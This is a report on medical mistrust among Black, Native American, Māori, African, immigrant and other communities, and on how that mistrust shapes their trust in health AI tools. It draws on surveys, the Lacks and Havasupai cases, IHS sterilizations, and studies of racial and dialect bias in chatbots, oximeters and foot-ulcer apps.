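HIPAA covers Medicaid programs, so extending it to chatbots would not by itself remove the fear of punishment. A company that keeps little data, or deletes it quickly, has less to hand over.

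The episode also seems to have changed how immigrants use health care. State Medicaid officials and representatives of health care providers told the court that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and using less emergency and preventive care. Their statements supported one side in a lawsuit and do not measure how many people left. Still, they suggest that fear of data sharing can affect people's use of care as well as their attitudes to technology.

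### Profit without return

The best-known American case of profit from a patient's body is that of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman treated for cervical cancer at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 1951. Her doctors took cells from her tumor without her knowledge. She died that year, but her cells kept dividing in the laboratory, which no human cells had done before. Researchers around the world used them and companies sold them, while her family received nothing and did not learn of the cells for more than 20 years.

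In 2013, researchers published the genome of Henrietta Lacks's cells without asking her family, although it could reveal information about her living relatives. The National Institutes of Health then gave family members a say in who could use the genome data. Lacks's estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2021, reached a confidential settlement in 2023, and has since sued other companies. The settlement left open what companies owe to people whose tissue they profit from, and a blood sugar reading typed into a health tool raises a different legal question. But the complaint is similar in both cases. A company builds something valuable from what patients supplied, without their agreement and without sharing the proceeds with them.

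Many people want those two things. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 230 adults from an academic medical center and a research database for *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, and 199 completed the survey.

| View | Share of the 199 |
|---|---|
| Trusted the health care system to treat their medical information with respect | 69.8% |
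| Felt comfortable with the use of their medical information to build AI tools | 64.3% |
| Wanted to be told if this happened | 91.0% |
| Thought they should be paid for it | 83.4% |

At least 110 of the 199 people (55%) must have been comfortable with the use of their data and also wanted to be told about it. People who ask for notice are therefore often willing to share their data, on the condition that they are told how it is used.

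Clinics do not usually meet that condition. Rinderknecht and colleagues give the example of a photo that a dermatologist takes to monitor a patient's skin. Developers can use it in AI tools without her permission once it is "deidentified". Removing her name reduces the risk that she will be identified, but it also means that nobody has to tell her how the photo is used, and developers can still profit from it without giving her anything in return.

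The people in this survey were probably more trusting than their communities as a whole, because they already had ties to a medical center or to research. About three-quarters had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half were under 35. About half were Black and over a quarter Asian, but only nine were Latino and four American Indian or Alaska Native, too few to learn much about either group. Trust in how the health care system treats medical information varied with income, and Rinderknecht and colleagues describe poorer patients as less trusting. That difference was barely statistically significant, and they tested many differences without correcting for the number of tests.

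### Worried, but sharing anyway

Some people share medical information with AI tools despite worrying about its privacy. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. About a third had asked AI about their health in the past year, and 41% of those users, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those who had uploaded information, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned.

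Some of this apparent contradiction comes from the word "privacy". Among people who used AI for health, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. They may want to keep a question from their family or doctor, and a chatbot works well for that, even though the company that makes it can keep a record. Others have little choice. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, about a third said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

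KFF reports the privacy answers by age but not by race, so it's unclear whether Black or Hispanic adults worry more than White adults. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to have asked AI about their mental health (21% and 19%, compared with 12% of White adults), and those conversations can include details that would do more harm if exposed than a blood sugar reading.

### The withholding dilemma

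A person who keeps her data to herself avoids some of these risks. But if many people in her community do the same, developers will have little data from the community, and their tools may work less well for its members.

Suppose a company trains a foot-ulcer app on 100,000 photographs, 5,000 of them from Black patients. If 60% of the Black patients withhold their photographs, 2,000 remain, and the app may become worse at recognizing ulcers on dark skin. But whatever the others do, one patient's photograph makes almost no difference to the app, while any harm from its exposure falls on that patient. Each patient can therefore have a good reason to withhold, even if the group ends up worse off. Rinderknecht and colleagues warn that ignoring minority patients' concerns could lower their participation in research and deepen existing biases in this way.

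The whole burden should not fall on people who withhold their data. A patient who cannot get an appointment with a dermatologist has no chance to contribute a photo. Others contribute without knowing it because nobody asks them. Sharing data also does not guarantee people a better tool, since the company may never check how well its app works on dark skin, or may charge more than contributors can afford.

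The right terms could make sharing data more reasonable, but they have to address the specific fear a person has. Paying people for their data addresses the complaint that others profit from it, but would do little for an immigrant who worries that her address could reach ICE. It could also lead poorer people to give up privacy that richer people keep. Some Indigenous nations go further and insist on controlling data about their members.

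Developers also need far fewer photographs to check whether an app works for a group than to train it. If the app catches about 80% of ulcers on dark skin, roughly 250 photographs of such ulcers would be enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. A company could ask a few hundred people for photographs, pay them, tell them exactly what it will do with the pictures, and delete the pictures afterward. The rest of the community would then learn how far to rely on the app without giving the company anything.

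## Are the tools less reliable for these communities?

A company that tested its app for detecting foot ulcers separately on light and dark skin could tell users how well it works for people with similar skin. A single overall figure can hide a large gap. Suppose 1,000 people each photograph a foot ulcer, and the app detects 95% of the ulcers among the 900 people with lighter skin but only 60% among the 100 with darker skin. The overall detection rate would be 91.5%.

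| Users | Ulcers | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Darker skin | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 915 | 85 |

The company can truthfully say that its app finds 91.5% of ulcers, but people with darker skin are a tenth of the users and have almost half of the missed ulcers. An update could raise the overall figure while making the app worse for them. If the app found 97% of ulcers in people with lighter skin and 50% in people with darker skin, the overall figure would rise to 92.3%.

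Those rates are invented. Among real tools, the evidence of a gap in reliability is strong for fingertip oxygen sensors, mixed for chatbots, and limited for foot apps.

### Why a tool may fail one group

The simplest cause of lower reliability is too few training examples. Developers usually adjust an image checker to minimize mistakes across all its training photographs. If only 5% of the photographs show dark skin, mistakes on them barely affect the total. Redness around a wound is also harder to see on dark skin, so software that has learned to rely on redness may miss an infected ulcer there. Training on more photographs of dark skin should help.

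A tool can be less reliable for some communities because it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the program treated them as healthier than they were. Parker and colleagues note that it missed more than half of the Black patients it should have flagged. Yet it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a company that checked only those predictions would have missed the problem.

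A tool for use at home could make the same mistake. If an app estimated the risk of foot ulcers from past clinic visits, people who avoid doctors out of mistrust would look healthy and be less likely to get a warning.

A chatbot can also repeat biased medical knowledge as fact, because the medical writing it learns from includes claims about race that doctors have since rejected. For example, standard formulas for years adjusted Black patients' kidney results, which made their kidneys seem healthier. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an early test in which Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about such claims, five times each. Every model gave some answers based on debunked ideas about race, and the answers varied between attempts.

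Doctors have held similar beliefs. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, half of a sample of white medical students and residents endorsed false claims about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who endorsed these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower.

Some newer models still link diseases with race in stereotyped ways. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 36,000 patient descriptions written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and found that both often repeated racial stereotypes about common conditions. But a model that writes stereotyped descriptions will not necessarily give real patients bad advice, and a different test is needed to find out whether it does.

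### Chatbots that know the patient's race

Researchers usually test advice for bias by giving a model the same case many times and changing only the patient's identity. In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested nine models this way on 1,000 emergency cases, with 32 versions of each patient, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when a case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The clinical details did not justify these differences.

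So the people who told Lee and Rich that AI cannot be unfair were mistaken, though the models in this test did not simply neglect Black patients. Extra care can also do harm, because invasive procedures have risks and a patient who reports pain but gets a mental health referral may conclude that nobody believes her.

Some later tests have found no gap. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain, which doctors have long undertreated in Black patients. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers gave them six short cases drafted with AI and gave most of them another 50 written by a clinical expert. Each case described a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either by stating race and sex or by using a name that suggested them.

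After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no reliable difference from the white male patient in any of the main study's 1,386 comparisons. For pain ratings on the expert's cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. But in a smaller first study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid.

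The models differed far more from one another. Depending on the model and its settings, the white man got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of the answers, although the expert preferred the lower dose in all 50 cases. For a Black patient in pain, the choice of chatbot may therefore matter more than how any one chatbot responds to her race. However, these models were told to answer as a physician, and the cases used clinical language, unlike what a patient would type on her phone.

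Results are similar for radiology. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on written cases, and four small ones in total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers made 108 such comparisons across the three models, and chance alone would produce about five significant differences at the usual threshold.

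In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a product that patients use themselves. In January 2026, they entered 60 cases, each in 16 versions, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. They described the patient as Black in half of the versions and did not mention race in the other half. In clear cases where the patient needed a doctor within two days, the advice was not urgent enough in 17.0% of answers for patients described as Black and 14.3% of answers when race was not mentioned.

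That difference could easily be due to chance, but the test was too small to show that the tool treats both groups equally. Black patients' odds of getting advice that was not urgent enough could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those of the other group. The lack of a significant difference is therefore much weaker evidence of equal treatment here than in the pain ratings, where Young and Matthews could rule out all but tiny gaps.

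Advice can also be correct but too hard to follow, which may leave a patient no better off than wrong advice would. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) asked language models medical questions while posing as patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The answers to Indigenous and intersex patients were more complex and less readable.

### Chatbots that see only dialect

Most people don't state their race when they ask a health question, but their wording may suggest it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of signaling race, using 14.8 million prompts. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for advice on health, salaries and the law. The health questions described symptoms and asked whether to see a doctor. The researchers signaled that a user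 was Black or white by stating the user's race, giving a first name or adding an earlier conversation. For Black users only, they also tested rewriting the question in African American English.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users appeared to get the more favorable answers with at least one signal, and white users did with another. A company that tests its chatbot only by adding "Black" to a question could therefore get the direction of the gap wrong.

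GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black 99% of the time when the prompt said so, but only about 10% of the time from dialect. One of the small models never made that guess from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. It seems to have reacted to the wording itself. Still, its average answers for the two groups differed by no more than 8%.

Dialect can also affect the search that some chatbots run before they answer. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) took 4,999 health questions that patients had sent to doctors online and used software to add features of African American English. They checked how highly six search programs ranked the doctor's answer to each question among 112,165 answers. A program scored 1 if it ranked that answer first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

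All six programs had average scores 0.02 to 0.05 lower on the rewritten questions. Some of the rewriting was clumsy, though. One question became "how might can that renal functions be monitored", which a search program might struggle with whatever the dialect. Tang and colleagues therefore also tested 647 real questions that a classifier identified as African American English. The gap was larger, at 0.03 to 0.09, and statistically significant for five of the six programs. But those patients had also asked about different problems, some of which may have been harder to match.

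The gap appears in both tests, so it is probably real. Translating the questions into standard English did not close it. The gap's effect on patients is unknown, because a chatbot may still answer well when the best document is ranked third instead of first.

### Failures with no sign of race

Patients can get worse answers just because they do not write like doctors. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three ways, none of which mentioned race. The first version used clinical language. In the second, the patient talked about money and work. In the third, the patient talked about family and tradition and used metaphors for symptoms.

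Twelve open models chose the right answer 63.5% of the time for the clinical version, 54.6% for the version about money and 53.1% for the version about family. In one case of dementia, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and most of the models wrongly chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations. Most chose the right answer for the clinical version, which used the words "no hallucinations".

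The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often contained extra details, so the way patients talk may not explain the whole gap. The models were also smaller than those behind the best-known chatbots. Still, the result should worry anyone who relies on tests written in clinical language. The gap fell by about half when Singh and colleagues had the models turn the patient's story into a clinical summary before answering, a step that a company could build into its product.

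A tool can also harm one group more than others even when it treats everyone alike. ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of patients with clear emergencies to the emergency room, but that average covers only two conditions. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, it underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. It made no such mistake in 128 answers about strokes and other textbook emergencies. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to die of asthma, so a tool that misjudges asthma equally badly for everyone could still lead to proportionally more deaths among Black Americans.

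Newer chatbots may be better at this. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems. The questions were different, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Sensors and cameras at home

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light gets through. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and the device tends to read too high on darker skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests from hospital patients in Michigan. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, which usually seems acceptable, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white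 patients. At home, someone with pneumonia might not seek help because of a falsely high reading.

The researchers compared patients by race and did not measure skin color, so the results cannot predict the error for a particular person. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test medical oximeters on more people and across a wider range of skin tones. The proposal did not cover the cheaper oximeters sold for sports or general wellness, which many people use at home.

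Watches usually measure heart rate with green light, which melanin absorbs strongly, but the evidence that they are less accurate on darker skin is weaker. Bent and colleagues tested several devices on 53 people in 2020 and found no significant difference in accuracy by skin tone. Movement caused much larger errors. In a 2022 review, four of ten studies found that watches measured heart rate less accurately on darker skin. A glucose patch avoids this particular problem because it measures sugar chemically, in the fluid under the skin.

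Direct evidence on foot apps is limited. Baseman and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best programs for recognizing ulcers do worse on people of color, but they do not say how large the gap is. They also helped collect a new set of foot photographs from people of color with diabetes, taken in everyday conditions. The woman with the foot app has good reason to ask about accuracy on skin like hers, but the invented 60% is not an estimate of what she would find.

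AI can also reach people whom ordinary care misses. People with diabetes should have their eyes checked every year because the disease can cause blindness. Johns Hopkins Medicine put cameras with AI into some of its primary care clinics so patients could have the check without a separate visit to an eye doctor. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Black patients with diabetes who had the yearly check rose by 12.2 percentage points at those clinics and fell by 0.6 points at the others.

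The clinics were not chosen at random, and more checks do not prove that fewer people lost their sight. But a tool that misses some disease can still find more of it than a specialist many patients never see. Suppose 100 people in a community have eye disease. If 40 of them see a specialist who finds 95% of cases, the specialist finds 38. If 70 of them use an AI camera that finds 85%, it finds about 60. Finding more cases helps only if a clinic then treats them.

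### What a user can check herself

The woman with the foot app can ask its maker how many ulcers on dark skin the app was tested on and how many it found. Both numbers matter because a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If the app found 18 of 20, it could plausibly detect anywhere from about 70% to 97% of such ulcers.

She can also try the app on an ulcer that a nurse has already found, but a few successes prove little. An app that finds only 60% of ulcers has about a 22% chance of finding three in a row (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). She can't easily notice the ulcers it misses, especially if diabetes has numbed her feet, so she needs someone to examine them.

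A patient with dark skin may be falsely reassured if she compares her oximeter with the one at her clinic, since both can read too high on dark skin. A blood test is more reliable. With a chatbot, she can describe her symptoms, when they began and any measurements in plain words, then ask again in different words. If the answers disagree, she should not rely on either, though matching answers can both be wrong. It may also help to leave out a relative's opinion that the problem is not serious. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice changed in 13.3% of answers when such a comment was included, compared with 3.3% when it was not, and the comment usually made the advice less urgent.

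When the app reports no ulcer, she needs to know how likely it is that she has one anyway. Suppose 5% of users like her have an ulcer, and the app correctly clears 90% of those who don't. If it finds 91.5% of ulcers, as the company advertises, about 1 in 200 people with a clear result has an ulcer. If it finds only 60% on skin like hers, the figure is about 1 in 44. She can't work out her own risk from the advertised average, even if the company calculated it honestly.

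## Does the same pattern hold in other communities and countries?

Findings about Black Americans may not carry over to Native Americans, who have a different history with medical care. If the woman with the foot app were Navajo, the clinic that offered it might be run by the Indian Health Service (IHS), the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans. She would have less reason to call its staff "money doctors", since the IHS does not charge her for visits. But doctors working for the agency sterilized thousands of Native women in the 1970s.

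### Sterilizations by the Indian Health Service

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on the sterilizations in *Investigation of Allegations Concerning Indian Health Service* (1976). In four of the Indian Health Service's twelve areas, GAO counted 3,406 operations over four years, 3,001 of them on women aged 15 to 44. The files it checked contained consent forms, but most of the forms did not meet the Service's own rules. The most common form did not record that anyone had explained the operation aloud, and it lacked the required notice that a woman could withdraw her consent. A federal court had ordered that staff tell patients they would not lose federal benefits by refusing. The government left this requirement out of its regulations, a serious omission because these women depended on a federal agency for their care.

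The auditors did not interview any of the women, because research had found that patients often misremember what they agreed to months earlier. Their count therefore cannot show how many were pressured or misled by doctors. The National Library of Medicine's *1976*, an entry in an online timeline, says that all 3,406 operations took place without permission, which goes beyond what GAO found. It also cites an independent study by Connie Pinkerman-Uri, a Choctaw and Cherokee doctor, who concluded that one in four Native women had been sterilized without consent, but the true number is unknown.

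GAO also looked into research on trachoma, an eye infection, at three boarding schools for Native children. For most of the study, which ran from 1967 to 1973, the researchers did not ask parents for consent. They considered it unnecessary because the IHS acted as the children's guardian during the school year. GAO concluded that the drugs posed no unnecessary risk, but a parent could accept that and still object that other people had made the decision without asking her.

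In February 2026, New Mexico's legislators approved an investigation of forced and coerced sterilizations, with findings due to the governor by the end of 2027 (Associated Press, *New Mexico launches investigation of forced sterilization of Native American women*). A group of 34 experts is now working on the report (DeDios, 2026, *Experts working on a state report about the forced sterilization of Native*). In the measure, the legislature argues that telling the truth about such abuses can restore public trust in government. It will be hard to tell whether it does unless someone measures Native patients' trust before the findings appear.

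### Whom Native Americans trust

In the 2021 survey by Robertson and colleagues, which offered respondents a choice between a specialist and an AI clinic, Native Americans' trust in hospitals was not much lower than other people's, although one might expect it to be.

| Respondents | Trusted their provider | Trusted hospitals | Trusted AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79.7% | 71.0% | 49.4% |
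| Black | 77.5% | 66.6% | 57.0% |
| Hispanic | 76.1% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Asian | 81.0% | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Native American | 82.3% | 69.4% | 43.7% |

Native respondents stood out for their low trust in AI companies. The question about hospitals was not specific to the Indian Health Service, so someone with a private hospital nearby may have had that one in mind.

Native respondents' apparent preference for the AI clinic looks weaker before adjustment for trust. Their odds of choosing it were then 1.26 times those of white respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. The odds ratio of 1.37 compares Native and white respondents with equal trust in AI companies, but Native respondents generally trusted those companies less.

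Some respondents read that drugmakers and insurers can bias doctors, but that the AI's makers had designed and tested it to be unbiased. This raised the odds of choosing the AI by 86% among Native Americans but had no significant effect in any other group. Native respondents may have worried more about the influence of money in medicine, but Robertson and colleagues tested eight such variations in five groups, so about two of the 40 results would look significant by chance alone.

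The survey's best hint that people who trust hospitals less turn to AI instead came from Asian respondents, whose odds of choosing the AI fell by about 17% with each additional point of trust in hospitals. No other group showed a clear effect of this kind.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have very high rates of diabetes. From 1990, members gave blood to university researchers looking for genetic clues to the disease. In 2003, tribe members learned that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes these subjects as highly taboo in Havasupai culture. The migration research also contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its origins, according to a New York Times article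 in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010).

The Havasupai tribe sued in 2004. Six years later, Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the samples, and give other help, including funds for a clinic and a school. The geneticist responsible maintained that she had permission for wider research, and Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (2010) notes that some members had signed forms allowing broad use of their blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether those signatures were enough to permit the wider research. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, call the remaining question for genetic research "bedeviling".

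The same question arises when someone accepts a chatbot's terms of service to ask about her blood sugar, and the company later trains a model on her message. But the Havasupai case also involved a harm that better consent forms could not have prevented, because a study of the tribe's origins makes a claim about every member, including people who never gave blood.

### A people's control over its data

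Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* describes two sets of rules that express this principle, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) and CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), as core requirements for health AI in Canada. In New Zealand, a health service group that reviews AI proposals treats data about Māori, the country's Indigenous people, as a *taonga*, or treasure, that requires Māori governance. *An example of governance for AI in health services from Aotearoa* explains that the group also asks whether Māori patients, clinicians and developers have taken part in the work.

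*Competing interests* examines how these rules conflict with the movement to make health data open to all researchers. Open data could help developers build better tools for small populations, but once anyone can download the data, a tribe cannot stop researchers from using it for another migration study.

Collective control could ease the dilemma over withholding photographs, because a tribe can bargain for its members in a way that one person cannot. The tribe could offer a company its members' foot photographs if the company agrees to report how well the app works for them.

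The arrangement has drawbacks. A tribal government may refuse a project that some members want, or approve one that others oppose. The United States has 574 Indigenous nations, and a company may need a separate agreement with each. Consulting a few representatives is quicker but may not satisfy people. In 2019, All of Us, a large federal research program, convened a Native advisory group. *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science* reports concerns that this was not enough.

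Writers on ethics broadly agree that communities should help design health AI. Khan, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, reviewed 18 articles relevant to Canada, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and 15 made this point. Their agreement does not show that patients trust the resulting tools more, and few researchers seem to have asked patients. In Australia, no one seems to have published a study yet of what Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients think of health AI.

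### Māori with asthma

In New Zealand, Jayamini, Mirza and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 Māori people with asthma, 17 of them women, for *Perceptions Toward Using Artificial Intelligence and Technology for Asthma Attack Risk Prediction*. A Māori member of the team conducted the interviews and recruited people partly through her own networks, so participants may have been more open with her than with a stranger.

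Many participants knew little about AI, and some feared it because of films or what they had read about AI taking over the world. After the interviewer explained how it could predict asthma attacks, most responded positively. One woman who had felt nervous said it was "not as scary as I imagined". This suggests that some of the fear came from unfamiliarity, although people may also have wanted to be polite to the interviewer.

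An explanation was not enough for everyone. One 37-year-old woman said she would be dead if she had relied on technology. Asked who helped her manage her asthma, she answered, "It's me, not our system." Someone who doubts both medicine and technology, as she did, would not necessarily turn to an app to avoid a doctor.

Several participants also wanted to hear about the tool face to face from another Māori person, and a few from an elder. Some wanted an option in the Māori language, and others asked for plain English without abbreviations. One participant asked how a prediction would help during an attack "in the middle of nowhere", much as the woman in the Google workshops pointed out that AI does not hand out medicine.

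Jayamini and colleagues write that the experience of colonization makes these concerns worse. That is plausible, but the quotations in their article are mostly about films, lack of information and poor care. The researchers acknowledge that they did not explore how Māori culture and knowledge affect people's experience of technology.

### Experts and the public in Africa

French colonial medicine left lasting suspicion in parts of Central Africa, which might lead people there and elsewhere in Africa to distrust health AI from abroad. Many African experts expect such distrust. For *Nteasee* (2025), Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues interviewed 50 specialists in health, policy and AI across 17 countries and surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa.

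The experts traced some of the mistrust to colonialism and to marginalization by richer countries. A public health researcher in Tanzania said people might think that "these people are still trying to continue to control us". A Kenyan doctor feared that foreign developers would mine Africans' data. They attributed other mistrust to misunderstanding. A South African researcher said people were misinformed about what AI is and can do, rather than rejecting AI itself. These explanations call for different responses, since the Kenyan doctor would not learn what a company does with the data by being taught how AI works.

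The public was much more trusting than the experts' comments suggest. Between 74% and 78%, depending on the question's wording, said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI. Yet 45% saw some connection between AI and colonialism, and 66% thought AI would probably empower rich countries at Africa's expense. At least 40% must therefore have held this last view and still expected to trust such an intervention.

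Unlike the American experiments on doctors and AI, the survey also tested whether people respond differently to local and international organizations. Respondents read about an organization collecting data to develop AI tools, which the researchers randomly presented as either an international body called HealthMax or a local one called HealthMax Afrique. Privacy concerns were high for 56% of those who read about the international body and 46% of those who read about the local one, so the local name apparently made people somewhat less worried about their data. Ratings of exploitation and colonialism did not differ significantly.

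The gap between experts and the public may come partly from who answered the survey. It was online, in English, and open only to people with at least a high school education who already knew something about AI. More than half of the respondents were under 30. The survey missed the people most likely to have the fears the experts described, such as older villagers who speak no English. The experts were mostly describing other people's mistrust. Google funded the study and employed the researchers, although they did not tell respondents who was behind the survey.

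Asiedu and colleagues asked clinicians about a hypothetical foreign tool with several flaws. Nine said its worse performance for African Americans would affect their decision most, because they considered their own patients similar. Only a third of the public said they would still use a tool that was less accurate for some group of people.

### Britain

Care from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is free at the point of use, so British patients have less reason than American ones to suspect that a doctor orders tests for the money, but they may still worry about where the NHS sends their records. In 2017, Britain's data regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving the records of about 1.6 million patients to Google's AI company DeepMind for work on a kidney app. Under an agreement that took effect the same year, the NHS gave the Home Office patients'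 addresses to help it trace people for immigration enforcement. The government sharply restricted this data sharing in 2018, after members of Parliament objected.

Immigrants had most to fear from the second arrangement, but it is unclear how much either arrangement affected ethnic minority patients' trust in AI. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026) reports on four focus groups with 21 people, who were members of the public, health professionals, older school students and retired adults. The study grouped people by age and occupation, so it cannot show whether, for example, British Pakistani patients trust the NHS's use of AI less than white patients do. The British survey of Black parents about prenatal testing used the GBMMS, which does not mention AI. A British study could ask patients of different ethnic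 groups separately about their own doctor, the NHS, the Home Office and a technology company, since trust in one may not extend to the others.

### LGBTQ people, disabled people and migrants

Some research in Shukla and colleagues' review describes medical mistrust among minority groups as "self-preservation". For an LGBTQ patient, this may mean hiding a relationship from a doctor who might disapprove. The patient can still ask a chatbot questions that would reveal the relationship. In interviews that Zilin Ma and colleagues published in 2024, 18 LGBTQ+ people described using chatbots for mental health support. They relied on the chatbots, probably because they lacked support elsewhere, but the responses often failed to account for difficulties specific to LGBTQ people. This resembles the use of AI without trust among Black adults in the Word In Black survey. Confiding in a chatbot also carries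 a particular risk in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, where gay sex is a crime and a stored conversation could become evidence.

It can be hard to tell whether a disabled person distrusts a tool or has difficulty using it. A woman whose diabetes has damaged her eyesight may be unable to photograph the sole of her foot for an app. If she stops using the app, its maker could wrongly assume that she distrusts it. Whether disabled people's experiences with doctors affect their trust in health AI remains an open question.

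It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for migrants who speak little English. Surveys in English, including the one by Asiedu and colleagues, exclude people who cannot read the questions. A chatbot that answers in Spanish may be more useful to an immigrant than a hurried appointment through an interpreter. But a good translation will not reassure someone who has left Medicaid for fear that immigration officers will find her address.

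### What recurs and what differs

People in several of these communities ask what an AI tool's makers intend and who will control the data, and many judge the tool partly by how doctors have treated them. The evidence is uneven. The Māori participants talked more about relationships and poor care than about profit, and most of the African evidence on intentions comes from experts.

The communities differ more in whom they fear. The residents of the two apartment buildings talked about drug companies and doctors who wanted money. Native Americans have particular reason to distrust a federal agency and university researchers, while African experts worry about foreign companies and governments. An undocumented immigrant may fear the state more than any company, even one that sells her data to advertisers. In Robertson and colleagues' survey, trust in hospitals exceeded trust in AI companies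 by more than 20 percentage points among Native and white respondents and by about 10 points among Black respondents.

A supplier that reassures one community may therefore alarm another. In the African survey, a local name eased some worries about privacy. But for a Navajo woman, the local hospital may be the one that sterilized her grandmother, so she might prefer to get the foot app from a clinic her own tribe runs.

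## When is distrust reasonable, and when is it a mistake?

A Navajo woman may have good reason to distrust the hospital that sterilized her grandmother. But if that hospital offers her a foot-care app that works well and she turns it down, she may still lose a foot. People who want to reduce medical mistrust emphasize that risk, while their critics focus on what the hospital did.

### The case for reducing mistrust

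Deficit framing treats mistrust as a fault in a community, but the argument behind it is often humane. Foot checks, cancer screening and vaccines prevent deaths. If mistrust keeps people from using them, reducing that mistrust could save lives, no matter who caused it.

In *Towards a More Inclusive and Dynamic Understanding of Medical Mistrust*, Jaiswal and Halkitis (2019) criticize the framing but accept part of this argument. They write that mistrustful people use less health care and have more trouble managing HIV, cancer and diabetes, and that the results may be similar whether the mistrust comes from "fact or fallacy". People who stop relying on doctors usually rely on something else, which may be worse. Shukla and colleagues write that mistrust can lead people to believe medical misinformation or take drugs nobody prescribed for them.

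*The State of Trust* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges' Center for Health Justice, reports that 17% of US adults say a lack of trust has led them to delay or avoid going to the doctor. *Determinants of Vaccine Hesitancy among African American and Black Individuals*, a 2024 review, covered 14 studies, all of which reported mistrust as a reason for vaccine hesitancy.

Black Americans' early doubts about COVID-19 vaccines had more to do with the government's motives than its competence (its "benevolence" than its "ability," in Mayer and colleagues' terms), according to *Confidence and Hesitancy During the Early Roll-out of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Figures on how well the vaccines worked therefore did not address their main worry. But the review also mentions a lack of clinics, transportation and insurance, so an unvaccinated person may simply have had no way to get to a clinic.

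### How much harm does mistrust do?

The evidence that mistrust damages health is weaker than some of these claims suggest. *Ubiquitous Yet Unclear* (Benkert, Cuevas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 124 studies of mistrust and health. Most measured mistrust and behavior at the same time, so they could not show which came first. Only 14 found a link between mistrust and a specific health measure.

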